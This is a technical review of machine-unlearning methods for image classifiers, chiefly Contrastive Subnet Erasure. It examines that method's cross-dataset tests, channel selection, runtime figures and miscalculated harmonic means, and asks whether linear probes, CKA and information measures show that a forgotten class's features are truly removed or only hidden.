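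Pramanik and colleagues choose classes that appear in two datasets, edit the network with training images from one, and test it on images from the other. They use three main pairs of datasets for single classes.

| Class | Dataset that defines it | Dataset that tests forgetting | Test images of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (airliner or nearest aircraft) | 50 |
| Truck | ImageNet (garbage, tow and trailer trucks) | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 |
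| Shark | ImageNet (white and tiger sharks) | CIFAR-100 | 100 |

The airplane test is small, so if the edited network recognised one of 50 airliners, its true recognition rate could plausibly be as high as 10 per cent.

The labels don't match exactly either. ImageNet also has a moving van class, which the truck mapping leaves out. If an edited network labels a CIFAR-10 truck "moving van", that counts as forgetting, even though the network has recognised a truck. Measuring the unedited network's accuracy on the same images would show how often this happens without the edit.

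Retain accuracy is harder to define across datasets. A network with CIFAR-10's ten labels has no label for most ImageNet classes, such as teapots, so the test has to leave them out. The supplement's mapping gives ImageNet counterparts for CIFAR-10's trucks, ships, cats and frogs, but not for its birds. If the test uses only those classes, it would miss damage to birds, which often appear against the sky, as airplanes do.

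A more serious problem is that the ratio of target to non-target variance also reflects differences between datasets, because Pramanik and colleagues take the non-target images from the evaluation dataset. In the truck test, the target images are sharp ImageNet photographs, and the non-target images are CIFAR-10 pictures blurred by enlargement to 224 pixels a side. Suppose a channel responds to fine texture and has a variance of 1 across sharp images and 0.1 across blurred ones, whatever they show. If its mean is the same in both sets, its ratio is about 10, and the method would probably select it even though it has nothing to do with trucks.

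Weakening that channel would make sharp pictures of every class harder to recognise. Little of this harm would show up in the test, which measures retain accuracy on blurred pictures that barely activate the channel. Retain accuracy may therefore look better on the evaluation dataset than it would on the source dataset. The forgetting result is less affected, since a channel that blurred trucks barely activate can't contribute much to recognising them. The bias is reversed in the airplane test. The texture channel's ratio is 0.1, so the edit would spare fine detail that could still identify an ImageNet airliner, which would make strong forgetting in that test more impressive.

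So a low forget accuracy would still show that the edit carries over to new pictures of the class, but not that it works on a dataset that wasn't used to make it, because the comparison images come from the same dataset as the new pictures. Taking the comparison images from the source dataset instead would fix this.

The supplement describes Grad-CAM heatmaps for the cross-dataset tests, which mark the regions of a picture that raise the score for a chosen class. Before the edit, the maps highlight an airplane's fuselage, wings and tail. Afterwards they are faint and nearly uniform, and the network's confidence in "airplane" falls to about chance. Maps for automobiles stay sharp after trucks are removed, as do maps for trout and rays after sharks are removed.

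Pramanik and colleagues report that maps for warplanes also stay sharp after airplanes are removed. They count this as a success because they treat warplanes as a non-target class. But CIFAR-10's airplanes include military jets, so an edit that removed the whole concept should have weakened the maps for warplanes too. The evidence is also only a handful of pictures, too few to show how often the edit works.

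### How much does the choice of channels matter?

The most detailed results are for the running example, airplanes in CIFAR-10 on a ResNet-18. Pramanik and colleagues varied the share of total salience that the selected channels must cover. They also replaced the ranked selection with either a random one or an "oracle" that searches for the best set of channels in hindsight. The last column gives the harmonic mean $H$, recalculated from the accuracies in the same row.

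| Selection | Channels selected | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | $H$ as printed | $H$ recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked, coverage 0.70 | 12% | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Ranked, coverage 0.85 (default) | 18% | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ranked, coverage 0.95 | 31% | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Random | 18% | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Oracle search | 19% | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

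Raising coverage from 0.85 to 0.95 adds many channels but improves forgetting by only one point. Most of the edit's possible effect on airplanes evidently comes from the top fifth of the ranking.

The retain accuracies are odder, because the method does more harm to the other classes at a coverage of 0.70 than at 0.85, even though it edits fewer channels, all from the same ranking. The difference is about 270 of the 9,000 test images, too many to be explained by the choice of test images. A different random draw of bird and ship pictures might explain it, but the supplement includes no repeated runs. Alternatively, the edit may move some channels towards a mean computed mostly from airplane images, and the additional channels edited at 0.85 may partly offset this.

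Ranked selection clearly beats random selection, but the random result is strange. In another of the supplement's tests, the unedited ResNet-18 has an accuracy of 0.95 on the target classes and 0.94 on the rest. If the figures were similar here, editing random channels lowered accuracy by 80 points on airplanes and only ten on the other classes. Editing channels chosen without regard to airplanes should harm all ten classes about equally. A random draw might happen to include the main airplane channels in one layer, but it's unlikely to do so in every layer.

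The ranked edit took 8.5 seconds and the random edit 0.3, so the random edit apparently skipped computing the eigenvectors. Without them there are no salience scores to set the strength of each channel's edit, so the comparison probably changed the strengths as well as the channels. The full procedure still did better than the random edit, by 13 points of forgetting and nine of retention, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that gain comes from the ranking. Repeating the random draw many times with the strengths held fixed would show how much the ranking contributes.

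The oracle improved both accuracies by just one point, after a search of two hours and 20 minutes. This is mildly reassuring about the salience score, which can pick a channel that only helps to cancel sky and carries no information about airplanes. If such mistakes did much harm in this network, a search should have found a noticeably better set. But there are more than $10^{100}$ ways to choose 92 channels from 512, so no search can try more than a tiny fraction of them, and a much better set than the one Pramanik and colleagues found may exist.

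### Checking the harmonic means

The supplement gives ten harmonic means in this group of experiments, and four of them don't follow from its own formula. Three are in the table above. The fourth comes from the smallest comparison set, where forget accuracy is 0.02 and retain accuracy 0.85:

$$H = \frac{2 \times 0.98 \times 0.85}{0.98 + 0.85} \approx 0.91$$

Pramanik and colleagues report 0.87. Rounding can't account for any of the four errors. All four reported values are too low, and all are for settings other than the default, so the default looks better than it should. With the correct values, its lead over the smallest comparison set shrinks from eight points to four, and its lead over a coverage of 0.95 disappears.

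If the accuracies are right, the comparisons between settings still hold, because they don't require the harmonic mean. But the accuracies could also be wrong. With the same forget accuracy, a harmonic mean of 0.87 would require a retain accuracy of 0.78, seven points lower than the printed value. Only the original predictions could show which number is wrong.

The same experiments vary the comparison set from 5 to 50 "samples per class", which may be counts or percentages. The running times fit percentages somewhat better. The run took 7.8 seconds at 5 and 9.2 seconds at 50, an increase of 18 per cent. Across the two comparison classes, the larger setting adds 4,500 pictures if the figures are percentages, but only 90 if they are counts. The run already includes 5,000 airplane pictures, so it's hard to see why 90 more would add over a second.

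This difference, between 1,000 comparison images and 20, matters to anyone with little data. It doesn't affect the accuracies at the default setting. Even with a tiny comparison set, the method wouldn't suit small requests, because it also uses every target image in the training set. UnAct, which weakens the channels most active on the unwanted class, needs far fewer target images. Muizz and colleagues report that, with five target images on CIFAR-10, UnAct was 0.21 points from a retrained network, while Selective Synaptic Dampening was 90 points away.

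### Forgetting eight classes out of ten

Pramanik and colleagues also removed six, seven and eight CIFAR-10 classes at once from a ResNet-18. They compared the results with retraining and with DELETE, a method that trains the network to forget. Each cell shows forget accuracy followed by retain accuracy.

| Classes removed | Unedited network | Retrained network | DELETE | Contrastive Subnet Erasure |
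|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.91 | 0.15 / 0.86 | 0.04 / 0.92 |
| Seven | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.90 | 0.17 / 0.84 | 0.05 / 0.91 |
| Eight | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.89 | 0.19 / 0.82 | 0.06 / 0.90 |

Contrastive Subnet Erasure beats DELETE on both measures in every row. But with eight classes erased, a retain accuracy of 0.90 is weak evidence of how much of the network's knowledge survived, because only two classes remain and guessing between them would be right half the time. If those two were frogs and ships, a network that could only tell animals from vehicles would still score very well.

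The retrained network is also a weak baseline, so the edited network's slightly higher retain accuracy is not very impressive. The retrained network scored 0.89 with only two classes to distinguish, while the unedited network scored 0.94 on the remaining classes with all ten labels to choose from. The smaller training set may explain some of this gap, but the retrained network may simply not have trained long enough.

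Masking the eight unwanted outputs would beat every method in the table. Forget accuracy would be zero. Retain accuracy would be at least 0.94, because masking removes only wrong answers for pictures of the two remaining classes. Accuracy in this test can therefore reveal a bad edit, but it can't show that editing the encoder is better than masking the outputs. Pramanik and colleagues also compare the features before and after the edit, which is a more direct test of whether the feature is gone.

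The comparison may be unfair to DELETE. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) introduced DELETE as a method that works without access to the retained data, but Pramanik and colleagues fine-tuned it on the retained images. They also used the same learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and ten passes over the data for all five competing methods that require training. A fair comparison would tune each one separately.

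That schedule gets shorter as the task gets harder. Removing six classes leaves 20,000 training images, or about 3,130 updates with batches of 64. Removing eight leaves 10,000 images and about 1,570 updates. DELETE's forget accuracy rises from 0.15 to 0.19 over the same range, as one would expect if it were running out of training time. The table supports the claim that Contrastive Subnet Erasure can suppress many classes at once, but it is much weaker evidence that the method is better than DELETE at its best.

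### Forgetting one person

For the face experiment, Pramanik and colleagues used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. They put 80 per cent of the people in the training set and the rest in the test set, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the training set, and then edited it to forget one person with at least 50 photographs. The supplement reports that verification accuracy (how often the model correctly tells whether two photographs show the same face) dropped to near chance for this person, and that heatmaps for other people stayed focused on their faces. It gives no figures for the forgotten person or the others.

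The collection averages 2.3 photographs per person, so someone with 50 is far from typical. With two photographs, the method would have to estimate everything specific to a face from at most two directions in feature space. The data were also split by person, and the network must have learned the target person from the training set, so all of that person's photographs were in it. Unless Pramanik and colleagues held some back, they had no new photographs to test whether the edit stopped the network from recognizing the face in general or only in the photographs used for training.

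Pramanik and colleagues also define a membership inference attack, which uses the network's error on an image to predict whether the image was in the training data. An attack accuracy of 0.5 is no better than chance. The definition requires all the target class's training images and an equal number of its test images, which is impossible on the standard datasets. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of airplanes but only 1,000 test images, and an ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images and 50 test images. They presumably used fewer training images than they state. With 50 training and 50 test images, half of them reserved for choosing the threshold, the attack's accuracy would have a standard error of about seven percentage points. This problem affects only the privacy results, not the class accuracies.

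### Eight minutes or eight seconds?

In the supplement's comparison of running time and memory, Contrastive Subnet Erasure takes eight minutes to remove airplanes on one A100 graphics processor. The five methods that require training take 48 to 72 minutes and use 5.2 to 6.1 gigabytes of memory, compared with 4.5 for Contrastive Subnet Erasure. Other methods that calculate an edit directly are about as fast, with ESC taking seven minutes and LEACE six.

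The coverage experiment gives an "end-to-end" runtime of 8.5 seconds for the same edit on the same kind of network. This shorter figure may leave out the time needed to run the images through the network, but the supplement's other figures suggest that this step would take much less than eight minutes. DELETE makes ten passes over 45,000 images in an hour, or 125 images per second, including the extra work of training. At that speed, the 6,000 images that Contrastive Subnet Erasure needs would take 48 seconds.

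The edit is faster than ten passes of training whether it takes eight minutes or 8.5 seconds. How much faster depends on the number of passes, which Pramanik and colleagues chose. One pass would take the trained methods only about five to seven minutes, so a method that worked after a single pass would be about as fast as an eight-minute edit, but still much slower than an 8.5-second one.

SCRUB, one of the rival methods in the cost comparison, may not be the published method of that name. The supplement describes it in one place as removing a fixed number of directions from each layer, with no training. In its discussion of earlier work, the supplement instead describes SCRUB as a distillation method, in which the network learns from a teacher network's outputs on the remaining data. Until someone establishes which version Pramanik and colleagues ran, the "SCRUB" results are weak evidence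 about the published method.

### Evidence from outside the paper

As of October 2026, Contrastive Subnet Erasure appears to have no public code or independent replication. A project summary by Pramanik and colleagues adds one small experiment, on handwritten digits with an EfficientNet, a compact convolutional network. They varied the strength of several methods on a common scale from 0 to 1 and found that the other methods needed stronger edits or never made the network fully forget the target. But the methods change a network in different ways, so a strength of 0.5 in one isn't comparable to 0.5 in another. Rescaling one method's settings would shift its results along the scale without changing any of the networks it can produce. Plotting retain accuracy against forget accuracy would avoid this problem.

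## Is the feature removed, or only kept from the output?

An edit can bring forget accuracy to zero without changing any feature. In the network with one sky channel and one tail-fin channel, the airplane picture scores 8 for "airplane" and 7 for "bird". If we lower the constant in the airplane score by 2, the network predicts "bird", but the tail-fin channel still has the value 0.5. Adding the 2 back restores the original classifier. This may not matter to someone who sees only the labels, but anyone who has the weights, or who uses the encoder's output for another purpose, still has everything the network learned about airplanes.

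### Zero accuracy from one constant

Hatami and colleagues varied the final layer's constant (bias) for one class in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Forget accuracy fell substantially, although they changed no other weight. They also compared DAMP, their projection built from class means, with masking the unwanted output. When they removed single classes from a ResNet-18, masking gave zero forget accuracy on all four datasets and the highest retain accuracy on three. On CIFAR-10, retain accuracy was 86.8 per cent with masking, 86.2 with DAMP and 86.0 after retraining.

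Training can also produce the same trick. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the constant $b_k$ is $p_k - y_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for images of that class and 0 for all others. If a method trains only on images of other classes, $y_k$ is always 0 for airplanes, so every step lowers the airplane constant. Hatami and colleagues found that several methods had pushed the forgotten class's constant far below zero. But a network retrained without the class has this shift too, so a negative constant doesn't show that the feature survived.

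DAMP produces no such shift, and Hatami and colleagues take this as a sign that it removes the feature itself. But DAMP leaves all constants unchanged by design, so it could not have produced a shift. Its strongest edit is usually to the weights of the classification head, which is also a change at the output. The researchers also gave the edited network the same shift in its constants as the retrained one, and neither accuracy changed. Forget accuracy was already zero, so a lower constant could not have reduced it.

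### Training a new head

A linear probe tests the encoder's features separately from the original head. Researchers freeze the encoder, replace the head with a new linear classifier and train that classifier with the correct labels for every class. If it recognises airplanes, the features still separate them from the other classes.

Lee and colleagues, who developed ESC, base their Knowledge Retention score on this test. The score consists of the probe's accuracy on the forgotten images and its accuracy on the retained images. The table shows results for a small convolutional network on the forgotten class's training images from CIFAR-10. Layer Attack Unlearning is an earlier method that needs only the target images, and ℓ1-sparse prunes weights.

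| Network | Accuracy with its own head | Accuracy with a new head |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| Layer Attack Unlearning | 0.2 | 97.9 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 86.8 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 0.0 | 62.0 |
| ESC | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| ESC-T | 0.0 | 29.5 |

The nine earlier methods in the comparison had accuracies of 62 to 98 per cent with a new head. Layer Attack Unlearning kept over 99 per cent of the original accuracy, so it had hidden the class while barely altering the features. ESC-T scores better than ESC on ordinary forget accuracy but considerably worse on the probe.

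Lee and colleagues also measured how much each layer's weights had changed and found that most of the change in the earlier methods was in the head. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* analyzes the geometry of the last layer and similarly finds that the methods it examines mainly turn the head's weights away from the forgotten classes and leave those classes' features in place.

Editing inside the encoder does not guarantee that the feature is removed. Selective Synaptic Dampening shrinks weights throughout the network. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), after a ResNet-18 was edited this way, its own head recognised no images from the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, but a probe still recognised 70.2 per cent of them, compared with 98.2 per cent on the original network.

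### Where the encoder ends

ESC's good score depends on where the probe is attached. ESC projects the features just before they reach the head, and Lee and colleagues count that projection as part of the encoder. An engineer could instead fold it into the head's weights. The network would then compute the same ten scores for every image, but its encoder would be unchanged, and a new head would recognise 98.4 per cent of the forgotten images instead of 8.5. Anyone who receives the folded network can therefore undo the edit by replacing the last layer, which isn't possible with only the projected features.

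The same problem affects Contrastive Subnet Erasure, because Pramanik and colleagues fold each edit into the next layer. A probe attached to the channels that an edit weakens therefore receives their values from before the weakening.

Low probe accuracy is weaker evidence than high accuracy, because the probe may have missed information that remains in the features. If a projection removes so many directions that every airplane's features end up near zero, while other classes keep long feature vectors, a linear probe can recognise airplanes by their short vectors. It gives "airplane" a fixed score of 0 and gives every other class a negative score unless the features point strongly in that class's direction.

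One of Lee and colleagues' experiments may show this happening. On CIFAR-100, they raised the share of removed directions from 1.7 to 50 per cent. The harmonic mean of forgetting and retention fell only slightly with the old head, but it fell from 95.7 to 74.1 with a newly trained linear head, or probe. The old head is also a linear classifier on the projected features, so a fully trained probe should do about as well on the retained classes. The larger drop therefore means that either the probe recovered part of the forgotten classes or its training stopped too early.

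### Selectivity

A probe on the forgotten class alone would reward an edit that wrecks the whole encoder. Hatami and colleagues therefore subtract the damage to the other classes. At each layer $\ell$, their selectivity score is

$$S_\ell = \left(\mathrm{AUC}^{\text{before}}_{\ell} - \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{after}}_{\ell}\right) - \left(\mathrm{ACC}^{\text{before}}_{\ell} - \mathrm{ACC}^{\text{after}}_{\ell}\right).$$

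Here AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random target image above a random non-target image. ACC is the accuracy of a second probe that tells the retained classes apart. If an edit lowers AUC from 0.99 to 0.80 and ACC from 0.90 to 0.88, selectivity is 19 − 2 = 17 points. Masking has zero selectivity because it changes no hidden layer.

The earlier methods had weak, near-zero or negative selectivity when removing cats and dogs from a small CIFAR-10 network. DAMP came closer to the retrained network. Hatami and colleagues published these scores only as a chart.

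The two halves of the formula have different ranges, which complicates comparisons. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the first half can hardly exceed 50 points, while accuracy on eight retained classes could fall by nearly 80 points. The probe on the last features also bypasses DAMP's edit to the head, so selectivity there measures the effect of only the four earlier edits.

### Bringing the class back

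Some tests try to reverse the edit instead of training a probe. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of small artificial networks, suppresses one feature by retraining the output side and then restores the saved bias. It reports that this recovers detection when the two features lie in opposite directions along one line, so in that case the edit had evidently not deleted the feature.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active units from a large dictionary. The method finds units specific to the forgotten class, sets them in the edited network to their values in the original network, and runs the remaining layers. If the network recognises the class again, the paper counts the edit as suppression. But this test supplies the missing feature from the original network, so a recovery shows that the later layers still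 respond to the feature, even though the earlier layers may no longer produce it.

A removed class may also come back without anyone trying to restore it. Hatami and colleagues removed CIFAR-10 classes one after another from a small network. After random relabelling had removed airplanes and then automobiles, accuracy was zero on automobiles and averaged 44.5 per cent over the two classes, so accuracy on airplanes must have returned to about 89 per cent. SalUn gave almost the same result. Such a complete recovery is suspicious, because the second round of training may have included airplanes with their correct labels, in which case the network learned them again.

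### Forgetting at several depths

In *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) tried to remove classes from the intermediate layers as well. Their method attaches small side networks to the first three of a ResNet-50's four stages. It trains the ResNet and the side networks so that the features of forgotten images resemble those of retained images at all four depths. It also trains each depth to classify the retained images correctly. Deeper stages have more weight in training.

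They evaluated the result with two measures. The first, linear centred kernel alignment or CKA, compares the features of the same images before and after an edit:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

$X$ and $Y$ hold the old and new features, with one row per image and each channel's mean subtracted, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means the features are the same up to rotation and overall scale.

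The second measure comes from *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024). It estimates the mutual information $I_\ell$ between each layer's features and the label, meaning how much the features reduce uncertainty about the label. The information difference index is then

$$\mathrm{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \left(I_\ell^{\text{edited}} - I_\ell^{\text{retrained}}\right)}{\sum_\ell \left(I_\ell^{\text{original}} - I_\ell^{\text{retrained}}\right)},$$

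which is 1 for the original network and 0 for the retrained one. A negative value means that the edited network holds less information than the retrained one.

The table gives results for removing 100 random ImageNet classes. The edited networks listed all recognised less than 4 per cent of the test images from those classes. CKA is computed on the last features of those images, and IDI is given as an absolute value, computed over the last three blocks.

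| Network | Retain accuracy | CKA | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 77.6 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| DELETE | 77.2 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Contrastive unlearning, last layer only | 75.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| SCRUB | 65.7 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Random labels | 9.0 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Erase at the Core | 73.8 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

DELETE has the best retain accuracy of the edited networks but keeps most of the information. Erase at the Core removes nearly all of the excess but loses 2.6 points of retain accuracy. Its comparison with last-layer contrastive unlearning suggests that working at several depths helps. Lee, Kim and Kim's CKA measurements at three successive blocks of the final stage support this. At all three blocks, DELETE stayed close to the original network, while Erase at the Core moved further from it than last-layer unlearning did.

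Suppressing a feature more strongly does not always bring a network closer to the retrained one. Applying the losses directly to the intermediate features, without the side networks, lowered the index to −0.23.

### What a similarity score can show

Pramanik and colleagues used CKA to compare the network's features before and after Contrastive Subnet Erasure. Similarity was 0.96 on retained classes and 0.31 on forgotten ones, compared with 0.88 and 0.58 for ESC and 0.86 and 0.62 for DELETE. They also measured the correlation between the distances among class averages before and after the edit, which was 0.95 for retained classes and 0.28 for forgotten ones with Contrastive Subnet Erasure. These results are good evidence that the method changes the forgotten classes' features a lot and the retained classes' features very little.

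The low figure for forgotten classes doesn't show that the information is gone. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated channels with variances 10 and 1. Multiplying the first by 0.1 lowers CKA to

$$\frac{0.1^2\cdot 10^2 + 1}{\sqrt{10^2 + 1}\;\sqrt{0.1^4\cdot 10^2 + 1}} \approx 0.20,$$

although anyone can recover every value by multiplying by ten. Deleting the second channel instead destroys its information for good, and CKA stays at 0.995. The measure depends on how much of the variance an edit moves, whatever that variance says about the class.

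The same mismatch appears in real networks. On CIFAR-100, Lee, Kim and Kim report a CKA of 0.45 after training on random labels and 0.62 after Erase at the Core. By the information index, training on random labels left 0.93 of the excess information, while Erase at the Core left 0.29.

CKA computed only on the forgotten images also misses any shift that separates them as a group from the retained images, because it subtracts their mean. That shift alone may be enough for a probe to tell the two groups apart.

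The audit also lacks a retrained network for comparison. In the experiments of Lee, Kim and Kim, retrained networks had a CKA of 0.86 on forgotten ImageNet classes and 0.73 on forgotten CIFAR-100 classes, far above 0.31. The supplement doesn't name the dataset, the network or the number of classes forgotten. A correlation between distances needs at least three forgotten classes and three retained ones, so if the audit used CIFAR-10, at most seven classes were forgotten. With seven forgotten, the correlation for retained classes would be calculated from three distances.

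### Why attenuation can be undone

The formula for attenuation limits how much it can remove. The edited features are $h' = \mu + A(h - \mu)$, where $A$ is the diagonal matrix of the attenuation factors. Because no factor is ever exactly zero, $A$ has an inverse, and

$$h = \mu + A^{-1}(h' - \mu).$$

Now take any linear probe on the original features, with weights $w$ and constant $c$. A probe on the edited features with weights $A^{-1}w$ and constant $c + w^\top(I - A^{-1})\mu$ gives every image the same score:

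$$(A^{-1}w)^\top h' + c + w^\top(I - A^{-1})\mu = w^\top h + c$$

For a channel with a salience score of 5, which keeps 11 per cent of its deviation, the new weight is about nine times the old one. A newly trained probe at a single layer could therefore, in principle, separate the classes exactly as well as before. The edit also preserves the layer's mutual information with the label, because it is an invertible map.

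Without the ridge term, the ratios of target to non-target variance also stay the same, so attenuation doesn't approximate an ideal projection as Pramanik and colleagues claim. With the ridge term, the claim is partly right. In the earlier selection example, tail fins had variances of 1.6 and 0.4 and sky had 1.0 and 1.0, with a ridge of 0.007. Tail fins score 3.93, so their factor is 0.135. If the ridge keeps its value, the edited ratio is

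$$\frac{0.135^2\cdot 1.6}{0.135^2\cdot 0.4 + 0.007} \approx 2.05.$$

The ratio falls from 3.93 to 2.05, whereas projection would leave only sky's 0.99. The ridge works like a fixed amount of background noise, so a signal becomes harder to use as it shrinks towards that level.

DAMP has the same limit, because its factor $I - \alpha qq^\top$ is invertible unless $\alpha$ is exactly 1, which under its published rule requires a perfect probe at the last stage. By contrast, ESC's projection maps many feature vectors to one, so no later computation can distinguish them. LEACE goes further against linear probes, because it also removes any difference in means that they could detect.

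Noise, such as rounding error, can make the loss from attenuation permanent. Suppose a channel averages 10 and varies by about 1, and the edit shrinks its deviations from that average to 1 per cent of their size. In 16-bit half precision, numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/128 apart, so a deviation of 0.01 is barely larger than one rounding step, and most of the detail in the variation is lost. The folded form avoids this rounding loss because the network never stores the weakened value.

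The way a researcher trains the probe matters more. Many probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, and if the penalty is squared, it is 84 times as large for using a channel at 11 per cent of its original size. Plain gradient descent also learns from such a channel 84 times more slowly, because the shrunken value reduces both the gradient and the effect of each step. After a short training run, a researcher could therefore conclude that the class is gone when its features are merely small. Hatami and colleagues standardise the features before they train their probes, which would cancel the attenuation exactly.

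Later layers can destroy information that the edited layer still holds. Suppose a unit in the next layer outputs the tail-fin value minus 0.4, or zero if that is negative. Before the edit, the airplane picture's tail-fin value of 0.5 gives an output of 0.1. If the edit moves tail-fin values towards a mean of 0.25 and keeps 11 per cent of the deviation, the unit outputs zero for every picture whose original value was below about 1.6. It no longer distinguishes most airplanes from birds, and rescaling its output can't restore the difference.

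Most of a ResNet's shortcuts have no weights, so an edit can't be folded into them. If the edit is folded only into the next convolution, the shortcut carries the original channel values past it. Invertibility at one layer therefore doesn't determine how much information about airplanes remains in the features that reach the head. They could hold nearly all of it or very little, and the supplement reports no linear probe to measure how much.

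The face experiment comes closest to testing whether the feature is removed. Face verification normally compares the features of two photographs directly, without a classification head, and its accuracy for the forgotten person dropped to near chance. But a fixed distance measure doesn't rescale weakened channels, and a trained one might do so and recover the person.

### Is a retrained network the right standard?

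A network can separate classes that it never trained on. In the first table, the network retrained without the target class reached 41.3 per cent with a new head. Lee, Kim and Kim retrained a network on ImageNet without 100 of its classes, including Rottweilers. When they used that network's features to find the picture most similar to one of a Rottweiler, they still found another Rottweiler. This is to be expected, because the features that describe other dogs also describe Rottweilers.

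Hatami and colleagues want an edited network to behave as if it had never learned the class, so they compare it with a retrained one. They expect the edited network to keep low-level features that other classes share. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) gives a related reason not to judge by probe accuracy alone, which is that visual features naturally encode class structure. The paper counts only the accuracy above what that structure would produce. If the retrained network in the first table sets the baseline, SalUn's probe accuracy is 45.5 points too high and ESC's is 32.8 points too low. Accuracy that is too low can also be a problem, because an encoder that returns almost nothing for one kind of picture makes that kind easy to spot.

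Lee and colleagues, who developed ESC, want the edited network to hold less information than a retrained one. They argue that if a network can still use the forgotten knowledge through what remains, the person who asked for its removal will see no difference, and an attacker can work from the features directly. They also cite earlier work showing that retrained networks vary with their training settings and that different datasets can produce similar weights. They use the retrained network as the standard only for membership inference.

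The reported figures for retrained networks need some caution. The ResNet-18 and the vision transformer started from pretrained weights, so their probe accuracies of 54.7 and 66.6 per cent on forgotten classes partly reflect what they learned from an earlier image collection. Also, one test accuracy is printed as 87.8 per cent, but its harmonic mean implies 57.8.

Meeting the stricter standard can reduce accuracy on the retained images. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, ESC reduced a new head's accuracy on the forgotten test images to 0.6 per cent, but accuracy on the retained ones fell from 70.5 to 65.7 per cent. There was no such loss on CIFAR-10. According to *Hidden not Deleted*, a loss is to be expected when two features lie along the same direction, because a linear edit that removes one also removes the other. A nonlinear output can suppress one and preserve the other.

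The two standards suit different requests. Someone who wants the influence of their photographs removed can reasonably ask for a network equivalent to one never trained on them. That would not help someone who wants a face-recognition system to stop recognising them. Such systems are built to compare people who were not in the training data, so a network retrained without this person's photographs would probably still match two pictures of them. The right goal for this second request is the near-chance verification that Pramanik and colleagues report, which goes beyond what retraining would achieve.

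## Can something narrower than a class be suppressed?

Collecting a target set for a class is easy because the images are already labelled by class, but backgrounds, textures and object parts usually have no labels. One person's face is also a narrow target, but the photographs in the face experiment were labelled with names. BISE, which trains an on/off switch for each filter, needs at least approximate labels for the cue. To suppress a cue that nobody has labelled, a researcher first has to find it inside the network.

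Researchers also need a different measure of success, because the classifier has no "water background" class whose accuracy could fall. They divide the test pictures into groups by label and cue, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and report the accuracy of the worst group. A network that relies on the background does badly on waterbirds photographed on land, so worst-group accuracy should rise if an edit weakens that reliance.

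### Finding candidates with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers can look for candidates in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. From a layer's activations $h$, a common version computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of $h$. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_l |f_l|$, and the second term pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. Each entry is one dictionary feature. Column $l$ of $W_d$ gives its direction in channel space, and $f_l$ gives its strength in the picture. The dictionary can hold many more features than the layer has channels, so sky and tail fins can have separate entries even if they share channels.

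This training uses no labels. Afterwards, a researcher looks at the pictures that activate a feature most and names it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes 6,600 hand-annotated features from every layer of three vision transformers. In blind ratings, people found the features easier to interpret than single neurons at every layer. Features in early layers mostly responded to colours and lines, and those in later layers to object parts and whole objects.

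A feature with a clear name may still have little effect on the label. The autoencoder learns to reproduce activations, so a feature may be in the dictionary because it accounts for a lot of their variance. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set features to a very high value and measured how the output changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Only 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features in the last layer passed their threshold for a strong, concentrated effect.

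### SALVE: scaling the final weights

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained an autoencoder on the 512 numbers that a ResNet-18 passes to its classification head. The network sorted pictures into the ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. This autoencoder has no ReLU, so its features can be negative. For each class, the feature with the largest average activation, ignoring sign, counts as dominant. If $c_j$ is channel $j$'s entry in the chosen feature's dictionary column, the edit is

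$$w'_{kj} = w_{kj}\,\max(0,\; 1 - \alpha|c_j|),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A plus sign in place of the minus strengthens the feature.

SALVE's scaling factor is the same for every class $k$, so the edit attenuates channels towards zero, applied through the head's weights. It differs from Contrastive Subnet Erasure mainly in taking the attenuation strengths from a dictionary column instead of salience scores. Taking the absolute value discards signs, just as squaring does, so SALVE also weakens channels that only help to cancel the sky feature.

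Flovik measures how much a class depends on a feature by the critical suppression threshold, the smallest $\alpha$ at which the class's score, without its constant, reaches zero:

$$\sum_j w_{kj}\max(0,\; 1-\alpha|c_j|)\,h_j = 0$$

As long as no factor has reached zero, the left side falls in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises. Solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{z_k}{R_k}, \qquad R_k = \sum_j |c_j|\,w_{kj}\,h_j,$$

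where $z_k$ is the original score without its constant.

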